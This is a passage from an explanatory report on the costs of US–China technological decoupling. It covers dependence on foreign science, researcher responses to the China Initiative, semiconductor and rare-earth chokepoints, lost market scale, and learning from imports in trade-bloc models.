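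Other features of the simulation make the loss look too small. When it deletes a citation, it keeps the citing paper, as if its authors could have written it without the foreign work. But scientists who lost access to foreign research in the First World War wrote fewer papers. The simulation also counts a rerouted path as a full success, even if the path now ends in a much less valuable patent. And because every path starts with NSF funding, the simulation leaves out inventions that began with foreign-funded research.

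It is unclear which set of errors is larger. The results are more useful for comparing partial with complete closure than for predicting what American industry would lose. They are also for a break with the whole world, including Europe, Japan and Canada, so the United States would lose much less from a break with China alone.

### How much Chinese patents depend on American science

The same method does not work well for China, because citations in patents filed at the Chinese patent office favour Chinese-language papers and are patchy before 2010. Chen and Esposito instead searched English translations of the titles and abstracts of 6.7 million Chinese invention patents for scientific phrases from a dictionary of 27 million. For each phrase they found, they looked up all earlier papers that contained it and divided the credit among the countries where the authors worked. If "layered oxide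 structure" appeared in 200 earlier papers, 50 of them Chinese and 40 American, China would get 25% of the credit and the United States 20%.

China's share rose from 1% in 2000 to 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021. A phrase that appears in many Chinese papers may still have come from abroad, so Chen and Esposito also recorded where each phrase was first used. They separated phrases more than ten years old at the time of the patent from newer ones. The last column of the table shows the remainder.

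| Chinese patents in 2025 | China | United States | Elsewhere or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers containing the phrases | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| First use of old phrases | 3% | 41% | 56% |
| First use of new phrases | 46% | 12% | 42% |

The phrases have a median age of about 43 years, so much of China's rise comes from Chinese scientists publishing a great deal about ideas that began elsewhere. The rise is partly due to volume, since a country that publishes more papers will account for more of the papers that contain any given phrase. But it also means that a Chinese engineer can often learn an old American idea from someone nearby, and an embargo cannot remove that knowledge.

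An embargo could withhold new ideas, and this is where China's position has changed most. In 2000, 7% of the new phrases in Chinese patents had first appeared in China and 21% in the United States. If the figures for 2025 are a fair guide, cutting China off from new American science would affect about one new idea in eight, and cutting it off from all foreign science would affect about half.

But phrase counts give every idea the same weight, and the wartime evidence suggests that a few ideas matter far more than the rest. The 12% could include many of the most important ones. In highly cited journals, Chen and Esposito found a smaller Chinese lead, 27% to 22%, but the papers in those journals are a much broader group than the top 1% of papers. The United States also kept small leads in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing.

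Shared wording is weak evidence of dependence. A patent may contain ten phrases from Chinese papers but depend on one American result that its abstract doesn't mention. A phrase common in American papers may also have reached the inventor through a Chinese textbook. Translation seems to be a minor problem. For inventions also patented in the United States, Chinese papers accounted for 23% of the phrases in the translated Chinese documents and 21% in the English ones.

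The trend is probably more reliable than any single figure. It suggests that China would lose less from decoupling in 2025 than it would have in 2010, though the loss could still be large.

### What researchers do when collaboration becomes risky

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and trade secret theft that led to investigations of university researchers with links to China. In the same period the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, also investigated scientists with such links. Papers remained freely available throughout, so these measures show what happens when governments make contact between people riskier.

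*Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28)* (2022) found that the number of papers with both Chinese and American authors began to fall in 2019, before the pandemic, and fell more than the number of China's joint papers with the European Union. Collaboration between China and the United States in technologies that governments consider critical also peaked in 2019, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*. The United States nevertheless remained China's largest research partner.

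Jia, Roberts and colleagues followed over 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021 in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries, especially when papers were weighted by citations. According to SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a Stanford summary of this research, the United States and China both published less than the rest of the world in the fields that the NIH investigations affected most. Scientists said in interviews that they were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese partners, and that they lost talented colleagues and access to laboratories as a result.

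Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* that the China Initiative also hurt Chinese researchers with earlier American ties, lowering the average quality of their papers and the quality of their co-authors. This is consistent with the view that contact with foreign researchers has value beyond access to their published papers.

Some scientists responded by changing their subject. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of US-based scientists. The first group was 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013. The second was 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. After the tensions began, the first group received 17.5% less US federal funding a year than the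 second. By the end of 2021, 92% of the first group were still publishing, compared with 95% of the second.

Li and colleagues measured how far scientists changed topics by comparing the journals cited in their new papers with those cited in their earlier ones. Scientists with Chinese ties moved further from their old subjects after 2019. Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Among scientists who switched, those with Chinese ties no longer had clearly less federal funding. This comparison may overstate the benefit of switching, because the scientists who managed to change fields may also have been better at winning grants.

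Switching topics did not clearly protect scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers, and in the most politically sensitive fields it was associated with even larger funding losses. Papers on new topics also tended to receive fewer citations. When a scientist keeps a grant by leaving semiconductor research, the country still loses a semiconductor researcher. In a survey reported in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), some scientists of Chinese origin said they were considering avoiding federal grants or leaving the United States.

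Researchers may also have changed how they describe their work. Wagner compared computer science papers from 2014–2017 with papers from 2019–2023. The word "jamming" became about half as common in papers with Chinese authors but nearly five times as common worldwide. "Malware" and "cryptography" also fell much faster in the Chinese group. But "drone" rose faster in that group than elsewhere, so its authors did not avoid every military-sounding term. Each sample contains only a few thousand papers, so the frequency of rare words can vary widely by chance.

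China's turn inwards has causes other than foreign pressure. The share of its papers with foreign co-authors fell because domestic output grew faster, and it fell in every field that Wagner could analyse, including those with no military use. Chinese policy may also have changed. The Quincy Institute notes that China's five-year plan for 2016–2020 included a separate programme for international scientific cooperation and the next two did not, though it warns against concluding that cooperation has become unimportant.

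Growth in China's own research explains a falling share of joint papers, but growth alone cannot explain why the number written with Americans fell while the total with all countries rose. Chinese scientists probably replaced some American partners with partners from other countries, which would also explain how overall collaboration in sensitive fields could hold up while ties with the United States weakened.

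It is uncertain how much Chinese researchers lose by working without foreign partners. Wagner reports that between 2018 and 2022, China's papers with foreign co-authors were cited 1.7 to 1.9 times as often as the world average, adjusted for field and year. Citations to its purely domestic papers rose from 0.85 times the world average in 2018 to about 1.0 by 2025, though the latest figures are provisional. Part of the remaining gap must come from selection, since the best Chinese teams find foreign partners most easily and would write well-cited papers without them.

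## Inputs that no single country makes

A country that can read every foreign paper may still be unable to build what the papers describe, because it lacks a gas, a mirror or a machine that only foreign firms make. Advanced chips are the best-documented case. Making a chip takes more than 1,000 steps and about 300 materials, according to the European Parliament Think Tank (2022), and a large producer may rely on as many as 16,000 suppliers.

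### What makes an input a chokepoint

The harm from losing a foreign input depends on how many firms supply it, how easily buyers can use something else, and how long a new supplier would need to start up. An input is a serious chokepoint when it has few suppliers, no good substitute, and a long wait for new production. If only one firm makes a component but another component does the same job, buyers can switch at some extra cost. A stockpile can cover the loss of a component that has no substitute if a new factory could open within six months.

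BCG and SIA (2021), a consultancy and the trade association of the US chip industry, give the example of C4F6, a gas that chipmakers use to etch memory chips. World sales in 2019 were only about $250 million. Japan supplied 40%, Russia 25% and South Korea 23%. Once engineers have calibrated a factory to use C4F6, they cannot substitute another gas. Losing one of the three main producers would remove $60–100 million of gas, but it could cost makers of flash memory $10–18 billion in sales. Building new capacity would take two to three years.

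BCG and SIA count more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region has about 65% or more of the market. They count by market share alone, so they include inputs that buyers could replace by paying more. For example, a new chip factory in the United States can make the same chips as one in Asia, but it costs 25–50% more to build and run for ten years.

A country with plentiful electricity can also partly make up for a lack of efficient chips. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* compares Huawei's flagship AI server system with one of Nvidia's and finds that Huawei's needs 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing power. China has enough spare generating capacity to supply the extra energy, but a chip factory that lacks an etching gas can't make up for it with electricity.

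### Why small defects multiply

Suppose a product takes 50 steps, and a fault at any one of them ruins it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, 61% of the products work (0.99^50). At 95%, only 8% work. The economist Michael Kremer called this an O-ring process, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Suppose a country replaces foreign inputs with slightly worse domestic ones, and each replacement lowers the success rate of one step from 99% to 95%.

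| Steps with a domestic replacement | Products that work | Cost per working product (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 58% | 1.04 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 25 | 22% | 2.8 |
| 50 | 8% | 7.9 |

Replacing one input has little effect on a country's costs, but replacing all of them at once makes each working product cost eight times as much. This is one reason full autarky can do far more damage than the sum of several narrow embargoes.

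The example is too pessimistic in some ways. Factories inspect products between steps and throw out bad ones before spending more on them, and engineers raise success rates with practice. But chips take far more than 50 steps. If a process has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, 37% of the products work. If each step succeeds 99.8% of the time, only 14% work.

### Who makes a leading-edge chip

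Engineers design an AI processor with software that turns a description of what the chip should do into a layout of billions of transistors. Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. In the factory, or *fab*, machines coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects the pattern for one layer onto the photoresist. Other machines etch material away or deposit thin films. These steps repeat dozens of times, once for each layer.

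A packaging plant then joins the finished processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

The table lists the leading suppliers at each stage. It draws on Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025), on Rhodium Group for memory, and on older figures from BCG and SIA where these are more detailed.

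| Stage | Leading suppliers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and licensed designs | United States 68%, EU 25% | Evertiq |
| Photoresist | Japan 90% | BCG and SIA |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands, practically 100% | BCG and SIA |
| Chipmaking equipment of all kinds | United States 47%, Japan 26%, EU 18% | Evertiq |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors, 2019 | Taiwan 92%, South Korea 8% | BCG and SIA |
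| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea 85%, United States 15% | Rhodium Group |
| Packaging and testing | China and Taiwan over 60%; United States 3%, EU 3% | BCG and SIA; Evertiq |

American firms held more than half of the world market for etching machines, and more than half for deposition machines, in 2021. Japan is a major supplier of wafers and chemicals as well as photoresist. Its 2011 earthquake disrupted a quarter of the world's production of silicon wafers and three-quarters of the world's production of hydrogen peroxide.

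Some of these shares reflect who owns the suppliers, not where they produce. Micron accounts for the entire American 15% share of high-bandwidth memory, but McKinsey's *The future of AI and trade* notes that nearly all high-performance memory comes from South Korea. The fabrication figures are also out of date, because advanced production has since begun in the United States.

No country leads at every stage, but Rhodium Group argues that only China has a credible path to becoming highly self-sufficient in everything AI needs, including minerals, power and devices. The United States has stronger chip firms, but they depend on allies for machines, materials and fabrication.

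### How an EUV machine works

Of all these inputs, the EUV lithography machine is probably the hardest to copy. Chipmakers use it because finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength. The smallest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

line width = k · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and *k* depends on the printing process and is about 0.3 in good practice. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm) with an NA of 1.35, which gives lines of about 43 nm. A standard EUV machine uses 13.5 nm light with an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nm. A fab without EUV can print finer lines by splitting one layer over several DUV exposures, but each extra exposure adds steps and chances of error.

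The machine releases some 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second and hits them with a powerful carbon dioxide laser, because no ordinary lamp or laser produces enough light at 13.5 nm. The laser turns the tin into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Air absorbs this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum. Glass absorbs it too, so the machine needs mirrors where older ones use lenses.

Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of EUV light. After 11 reflections, roughly the number in a real machine, 2% of the light is left. If a less experienced manufacturer made mirrors that reflected 65%, less than 1% would be left, and each wafer would need more than twice as long an exposure.

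The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV machines, and it could not build one from Dutch parts alone. BCG and SIA estimate that a machine has about 100,000 parts from over 5,000 suppliers, with 32% of the suppliers in the Netherlands, 27% in North America and 27% in Asia. The German firm Zeiss makes the mirrors, Trumpf, also German, makes the laser, and ASML's American subsidiary Cymer makes the light source.

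Researchers first demonstrated the technique in 1986, after work in the United States and Japan, but chipmakers did not use it in production until 2018. ASML alone spent $8 billion on the last stage. A country copying the machine today should need less than 32 years, because it would know that the method works and could avoid many dead ends, but it would still lack the tacit knowledge of thousands of specialised firms. Even experienced chipmakers who buy a finished machine need time to get it working. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* explains that lithography systems take much longer to install and tune than other tools, and that a fab needs months to get its first group of tools working together.

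A stock of imported machines only postpones the problem. Rhodium Group expects advanced tools to degrade and eventually fail if their manufacturers stop servicing them. One way to get more out of older machines is to combine several chips in one package. Zeiss says this improves performance but cannot fully replace EUV (Kuo, 2026, *China's EUV gap keeps semiconductor catch-up in check*). Zeiss has an obvious interest in that view, but packaging does not make the transistors smaller.

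### What self-sufficiency would cost

In 2021, BCG and SIA estimated what it would cost each major region to build a complete chip industry large enough to meet its own 2019 demand. They assumed one local company per activity for their low estimates and three for their high estimates.

| Activity | Initial investment ($ billion) | Extra cost per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | 755–785 | 7–10 |
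| Equipment | 90–275 | 20–60 |
| Chip design | 30–95 | 10–35 |
| Materials | 15–40 | 5–10 |
| Design software and licensed designs | 10–30 | 3–10 |
| Total | 900–1,225 | 45–125 |

The United States would have had to invest $350–420 billion and China $175–250 billion. Chip prices would have risen by 35–65%.

Factories account for most of the spending, but other parts of the programme take longer. BCG and SIA allow two to four years to build a fab and bring it into production, but 5 to 15 years of research before domestic equipment, design software and chip designs are ready to sell. A rich country could therefore fund the whole programme and still wait more than a decade for these products.

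SIA had a reason to make full self-sufficiency look unaffordable, because its members stood to gain from the $20–50 billion in subsidies that the same study recommended as the sensible alternative. But several of the study's assumptions understate the cost. It leaves out failed projects and all growth in demand after 2019, and it assumes that firms stay as efficient when they serve only one region.

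That growth has been large. A follow-up study, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), projected about $2.3 trillion of private investment worldwide, mostly to build capacity that the industry would need anyway. This figure suggests that duplicating the industry would now cost much more than in 2019, though it is not a new estimate of the cost of self-sufficiency.

### How far American production has come

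The largest attempt to move advanced chipmaking to the United States is in Phoenix, Arizona, where the Taiwanese company TSMC is building a group of fabs. According to EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026), the project began in 2020 as a $12 billion plan. It has since grown to $265 billion, which is 63–76% of BCG and SIA's estimate of the cost of a whole US supply chain, and that money comes from one company that makes neither lithography machines nor memory.

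GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) describes the situation in early December 2026. Process names such as "3 nm" refer to generations of technology, not actual measurements.

| Arizona plant | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building finished in 2025; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
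| Third fab | 2 nm and below | Volume production due by the end of the decade |
| Fifth fab | Not announced | Construction began on 4 December 2026 |
| Packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction |

TSMC's first Arizona fab will make more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona* describes the fab's share of usable chips as comparable to that in Taiwan. The city expects Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below once the company has built all the fabs it has announced.

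So even very advanced production can be transferred if the company that already knows how to do it carries out the transfer, but the process is slow. TSMC started volume production at 3 nm in Taiwan at the end of 2022, almost five years before the date planned for Arizona. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reported in July that the company would start moving equipment into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026, after the building had stood for about a year.

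Intel makes its newest processors in Arizona with its own process, 18A, so the United States has an advanced chipmaker that does not depend on research done in Taiwan. Intel has had trouble winning outside customers, and Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance* still lists it as a challenger to the leaders, TSMC and South Korea's Samsung. The US government now owns shares in Intel, which it received in connection with the company's subsidy award, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. McKinsey reports that Samsung is also investing tens of billions of dollars in American production.

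All of these fabs need Dutch EUV machines and Japanese photoresist. AI processors also need Korean memory, and most of the advanced packaging still takes place in Asia. If the United States lost contact with Taiwan, it would keep the Arizona buildings and many of their staff but lose most of the engineers who develop TSMC's next process.

### Rare earths and the dependence in the other direction

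China cannot buy EUV machines, but the countries that make chipmaking equipment depend on China for magnets. The strongest permanent magnets contain neodymium, iron and boron, usually with a little dysprosium or terbium to help them withstand heat. These magnets go into electric cars, phones, robots and chipmaking machines. Neodymium, dysprosium and terbium are *rare earths*, a group of 17 metals. Rhodium Group reports that China refines nearly all the world's dysprosium and terbium and is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials.

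China used this position in April 2025, when it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Licences came slowly, and carmakers were among the first to run short of magnets. Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week in May, and Suzuki suspended production of its Swift model in Japan. A magnet is a tiny part of the cost of a car, but a carmaker cannot easily redesign a motor to work without one.

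In October 2025 China announced a much broader rule. Companies anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to sell a magnet made outside China, or a product containing one, if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1% of its materials. Rhodium Group doubts that China could enforce this everywhere, but selective enforcement might be enough to pressure other governments. In November China postponed the rule for a year as part of a truce with the United States. Its separate curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony also remain on hold.

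Replacements have been slow to appear. Rhodium Group cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average to develop, so a mine planned from April 2025 would open in about 2033. A mine is also of little use without a refinery. Rhodium Group finds that supply has become more concentrated, with China accounting for about 90% of the world's growth in supply of rare earths, graphite and cobalt since 2020.

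The main obstacle to refining rare earths outside China is economic. Other countries know how to do it, but factories in China account for more than half of world demand for the magnet metals, and a new foreign producer risks bankruptcy if Chinese prices fall. Governments can reduce that risk with guaranteed prices and long-term orders. China also has about 79% of the market for germanium, a by-product of zinc production that is used in fibre-optic cable. Its germanium supply may be easier to replace, because the United States, Canada and Belgium already have a small production network.

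These dependencies discourage both sides from cutting off supplies completely. If the United States stopped companies from servicing machines in Chinese fabs, China could withhold magnets, tungsten or molybdenum from the machines' makers.

### Does every chokepoint give way in time?

In July 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which imported about $400 million of them a year and used them to make $80 billion of exported chips. South Korean firms replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about a year. This fits some people's argument that restrictions on a single input always fail in the end because high prices and political pressure lead somebody to make a substitute. But the firms kept importing most of their photoresist from Japan, which went on approving licences, so nobody found out how long replacing it would have taken.

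Countries have been slower to replace Chinese rare earths. After China interrupted shipments to Japan in 2010, Japan financed a mine in Australia and reduced its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. This protected some buyers, but China kept control of dysprosium and terbium.

Chinese memory chips are a stronger example for the optimists. Rhodium Group describes China as totally dependent on foreign suppliers of memory in 2015. By 2026, the Chinese company CXMT was shipping ordinary memory two to three years behind the best, and YMTC, also Chinese, had 13% of the world market for flash memory. High-bandwidth memory has been harder, and CXMT aimed to begin mass production in 2026 of HBM3, a type that Korean firms had been selling since 2022. There is still no second supplier of EUV machines, although China is developing its own.

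The inputs that countries learned to replace fastest had a known production method and needed few other new inputs. Hydrogen fluoride, for example, is a simple compound, and the hard part is purifying it. An EUV machine, by contrast, needs advances in lasers, mirrors and control systems together, and ASML keeps improving its machines while others try to catch up.

A country that loses access to many inputs at once may wait a long time to replace them all, even if it is likely to replace each one. Suppose it needs ten replacements, and each has an 80% chance of being ready within ten years. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten are ready by then is 0.8^10, or 11%. In practice they are not independent. A country with capable engineers will tend to succeed at several projects, which raises the probability, but the projects also compete for the same engineers, which lowers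 it.

The successful cases also occurred in economies that still traded. CXMT's factories depend heavily on foreign tools, and South Korea could buy equipment and raw materials from anyone while it replaced Japanese chemicals. A country under autarky would also have to make the tools needed to produce its substitutes.

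## Smaller markets and fewer ideas from imports

A country that learns to make its own substitutes for imports still has to pay for research into the next generation of products, and its firms may have fewer customers to fund it. Its engineers also lose what they used to learn from foreign goods. Both effects could slow its progress.

### How customers pay for research

Research is a fixed cost. Designing a chip costs the same whether the firm sells one million copies or a hundred million. Suppose a design costs $500 million and the firm earns $100 on each chip after manufacturing costs. It must sell 5 million chips to recover the design cost. If it expects to sell 6 million, it goes ahead. If a fifth of those sales would have been in a country that has just closed its market, the firm expects to sell only 4.8 million and drops the project.

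Large firms spread this risk over many projects and often spend a fairly steady share of their sales on research. The table shows a hypothetical firm that spends 18% of its sales on research and then loses a fifth of those sales.

| | Before | After, same share for research | After, same research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Production costs | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Overheads | 12 | 12 | 12 |
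| Research | 18 | 14.4 | 18 |
| Profit | 20 | 13.6 | 10 |

If the firm keeps spending 18% of its sales on research, its research budget also falls by a fifth. It can keep the budget unchanged, but research then takes 22.5% of its sales and its profit halves. A very profitable firm can afford this for years, while one with thin margins cannot.

Under the idea production function with *a* = 1, if all the research behind a technology shrank by a fifth and then grew at 4% a year, ten years of progress would take 12 years. The delay would be longer for more progress, but would never exceed 5.6 years. Even that is much less than the 14 extra years for a country that has to replace 70% of the world's researchers, so losing customers should usually do less harm than losing access to ideas.

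### Did American chip firms suffer?

American chip firms are the main test case, because China is one of their largest markets. *Decoupling Risks*, published in November 2025 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, estimates what they would lose if they could no longer sell there. In 2024 these firms had sales of $318 billion, including $77 billion (24%) from China. They spent 17.7% of their revenue on research and development. ITIF assumes that this share stays about the same, so each lost dollar of sales cuts that spending by about 18 cents.

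| Scenario | Share of Chinese sales lost | Revenue lost at once ($ billion) | Research lost at once | Research lost in year 5 | Research lost in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales to listed companies | 10% | 7.7 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Partial decoupling | 25% | 19.2 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Considerable decoupling | 50% | 38.4 | 7 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| Full decoupling | 100% | 76.7 | 14 | 15.3 | 16.6 |

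Even after full decoupling, research spending would eventually grow. It would be about $57 billion in the fifth year, hardly more than in 2024, and $78 billion in the tenth, compared with $72 billion and $95 billion without decoupling. On these figures, the industry would reach a research budget of $72 billion a little under four years later than it otherwise would.

ITIF expects firms in other countries to take over the lost sales in proportion to their existing market shares. South Korean firms would gain $21 billion, European firms $15 billion, and Chinese firms only $9 billion. The Chinese share would probably be larger, since Beijing favours domestic suppliers. But if most of the money went to South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan, it would pay for research there, and American engineers could still learn from much of it. The United States would then lose less knowledge than one would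 expect from the fall in its own research spending.

ITIF wants the government to keep export controls to a minimum, and it takes its baseline figures from SIA, whose members would lose the sales. The result depends most on the assumption that firms spend a constant share of revenue on research. ITIF calls this assumption conservative, saying that firms usually cut the share when revenue falls. But a firm that fears losing its lead could instead raise the share and accept a lower profit.

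In *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Andreas Schumacher studied the 30 leading chip firms in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index. He used what their managers had told investors to identify the firms affected by the 2019 restrictions on sales to Huawei and those affected by the October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. He then compared each group's research spending in the two years before and after the controls, using the remaining firms as a comparison group.

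After the 2019 restrictions, research spending rose by about 30% among both the affected firms and the others. Patent filings rose by 21% among the affected firms and 12% among the others. After the 2022 controls, the affected firms raised research spending by 68% and the others by 27%. Patent data for that period were not yet available. Schumacher found no case in which managers blamed the 2019 restrictions for a decline in innovation.

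This doesn't mean that the controls helped. The firms that sold the most advanced chips to China also sold them to American data centres, where demand was booming. CSIS gives this as one possible explanation, along with government subsidies, close ties to innovative customers outside China, and high profits that could absorb a loss. The sample also includes only firms in the index in September 2024, so it leaves out any that had shrunk too much to qualify.

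In ITIF's mildest scenario, American firms lose 2.4% of their total revenue, and so 2.4% of their research spending. A loss that small would not be detectable in a comparison of two groups whose research spending grew by 68% and 27%. ITIF also models the loss of a whole market, while Schumacher studied controls that closed only part of it, so the two studies are compatible.

The boom has continued since then. According to Rhodium Group, American AI companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell AI chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025, while TSMC kept adding capacity to meet demand. When a firm can sell nearly everything its suppliers can make, losing one group of customers costs it little. The same loss would hurt more in a slump, but there has not yet been one under the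 controls.

Foreign firms that make chipmaking tools are already in a weaker position in China. Rhodium Group reports that, after growing very fast, the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales there fell at an annual rate of 3% over the seven quarters after the second quarter of 2024. The five largest Chinese toolmakers grew by 36% a year over the same period. Foreign firms still had about three-quarters of the Chinese market, but their share was shrinking.

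Such losses build up slowly, and a two-year comparison would miss most of them. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* studies Chinese efforts to do without American suppliers and suggests that the cost to US industry may, within a few years, harm American security more than the controls help it. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* warns that the controls may undercut the government's own plans for innovation. It is hard to say how much of this loss the controls cause, because China was trying to replace foreign suppliers anyway.

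### Can any country match the Chinese market?

When a country closes its border to imports, local firms that competed with them may gain customers. According to ITIF, Chinese chip firms sold $28 billion worth of chips worldwide in 2024, while customers in China bought $151 billion worth. These firms could grow several times over without exporting anything, if they could make the chips that customers in China need. After that, their growth would be limited by the size of the Chinese market, which is 24% of the world market. A foreign firm shut out of China would still have the other 76%, as long as the rest of the world stayed open to it.

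Rhodium Group argued in August 2026 that this condition is crucial, and that only a coalition can match China's scale because no single Western market is large enough. China has a protected home market and vast production capacity. High demand lets its firms cut costs, pay for research and justify large factories, and Rhodium Group expects the growth in Chinese consumption between 2025 and 2035 to be twice that in the United States. Rhodium Group proposes "China scale without China", a common market of the G7 countries, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan and a few others, with barriers to Chinese suppliers but strong competition within the market.

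A large home market can help domestic suppliers grow, as it has in industrial robots. Japanese and European firms used to dominate the business, but China became by far the largest buyer, and in 2024 Chinese suppliers accounted for most new installations there for the first time. China's share of world robot exports has more than doubled since 2020. Market size may also matter in mobile networks. Rhodium Group projects that in 2035 the United States and its partners together would buy more mobile network equipment than China, but the United States alone would not.

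The argument is weaker for AI chips. American companies spend far more on data centres than their Chinese rivals, so an American chip designer has a huge market without any coalition. It still needs allied suppliers, which is a separate reason to cooperate. Total consumption is also a poor guide to demand for a particular product, as robots and AI chips show.

A coalition might also fail to form. European and Asian governments want computing systems under their own control, and if each one favours national firms, the common market would split into smaller ones. Rhodium Group warns that this would duplicate factories and networks without enough demand to support them. China's industries, by contrast, produce more than the country can absorb, so their scale depends partly on the foreign customers that a coalition would take away.

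### How imported goods carry ideas

The second effect of lost trade is that firms learn less, because they have fewer foreign products to use or take apart. In *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2023), Góes and Eddy Bekkers, an economist at the World Trade Organization (WTO), built a model of the world economy in which firms learn from imported products.

The model works in steps:

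1. Firms in each industry buy their inputs from whichever supplier is cheapest after transport costs and tariffs.
2. Managers study what they bought and combine an insight from it with an original idea of their own.
3. As in Eaton and Kortum's model, they adopt the new method only if it beats the old one.
4. A year later, the improved technology changes who is the cheapest supplier, and the process repeats.

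A number β between 0 and 1 sets how much the supplier's productivity matters. The productivity of a new idea equals its original part multiplied by the supplier's productivity raised to the power β. Góes and Bekkers use β = 0.44, so learning from a supplier that is twice as productive makes the new idea 36% more productive (2^0.44 = 1.36).

Trade shares therefore determine which ideas arrive. With one industry and two countries, the flow of new ideas at home is proportional to

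h^(1−β) · T_home^β + (1−h)^(1−β) · T_foreign^β

Here *h* is the share of inputs that firms buy at home, and *T* is each country's level of technology. The table applies this formula to three invented countries that import 30% of their inputs and then stop importing.

| Home technology | Foreign technology | New ideas with imports | New ideas without imports | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.76 | 1.00 | −43% |
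| 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.00 | −25% |
| 4 | 1 | 2.02 | 1.84 | −9% |

The poorest country loses most because its foreign suppliers were much better than its domestic ones. The richest country still loses a little, since even a weaker supplier sometimes has a good idea. In all three cases, the country keeps the technology it already has but advances more slowly.

Firms choose suppliers on price and ignore this benefit, even though the ideas they pick up also spread to others in their industry. In the first row, the flow of ideas would be greatest if firms bought 80% of their inputs abroad. Even an open economy may therefore import less than is best for learning, and a tariff makes the shortfall worse.

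### What two trade blocs would lose

Góes and Bekkers divided the world into ten regions and grouped them into two blocs by how their governments vote in the United Nations General Assembly. The Western bloc contains the United States, the EU, Japan, other rich countries, Latin America and some poorer countries. The Eastern bloc contains China, India, Russia and much of Asia and Africa. In one experiment, trade costs between the blocs rise until 98% of trade between them disappears. In a milder one, each bloc raises its tariffs on the other by 32 percentage points. Both experiments run to 2040.

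Regions in the Western bloc lose between 1% and 8% of their real income, with a median of 4%. Those in the Eastern bloc lose between 8% and 12%, with a median of 10.5%. India shows why the East loses more. The ordinary effects of losing trade, such as more expensive goods, reduce its income by only 1–2%, because most of what it buys is made at home. Getting fewer ideas from imports reduces its income by another 7–10%. Russia, which is richer than India and buys fewer inputs from the West, loses almost nothing this way.

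Latin America's losses are 100–150% larger if it joins the Eastern bloc than if it joins the Western bloc, almost entirely because it would then learn from less productive suppliers.

If only electronic equipment stops crossing between the blocs, losses range from 0.4% to 1.9%. China's electronics industry loses about as much productivity as in a complete split, but most other Chinese industries are almost unaffected. A government can therefore limit losses across the economy by restricting trade in only one sector, but this does little to reduce that sector's losses.

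In the model, the Western bloc's regions become poorer because they trade less, but their technology advances nearly as fast as before. This is because Góes and Bekkers measure technology by each industry's average output per worker in 2014, and by that measure Western firms had little to learn from Chinese suppliers. But a Chinese battery or drone company can lead the world even if the average for all of Chinese electronics is low, and Chinese industry has advanced a great deal since 2014.

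The strength of learning is also uncertain, because nobody observes β directly. Góes and Bekkers simulated the years 2004 to 2019 with different values of β and chose the one that best matched the average and the spread of economic growth across regions.

| Value of β | Average simulated growth per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% |
| 0.40 | 3.1% |
| 0.44 | 3.6% |
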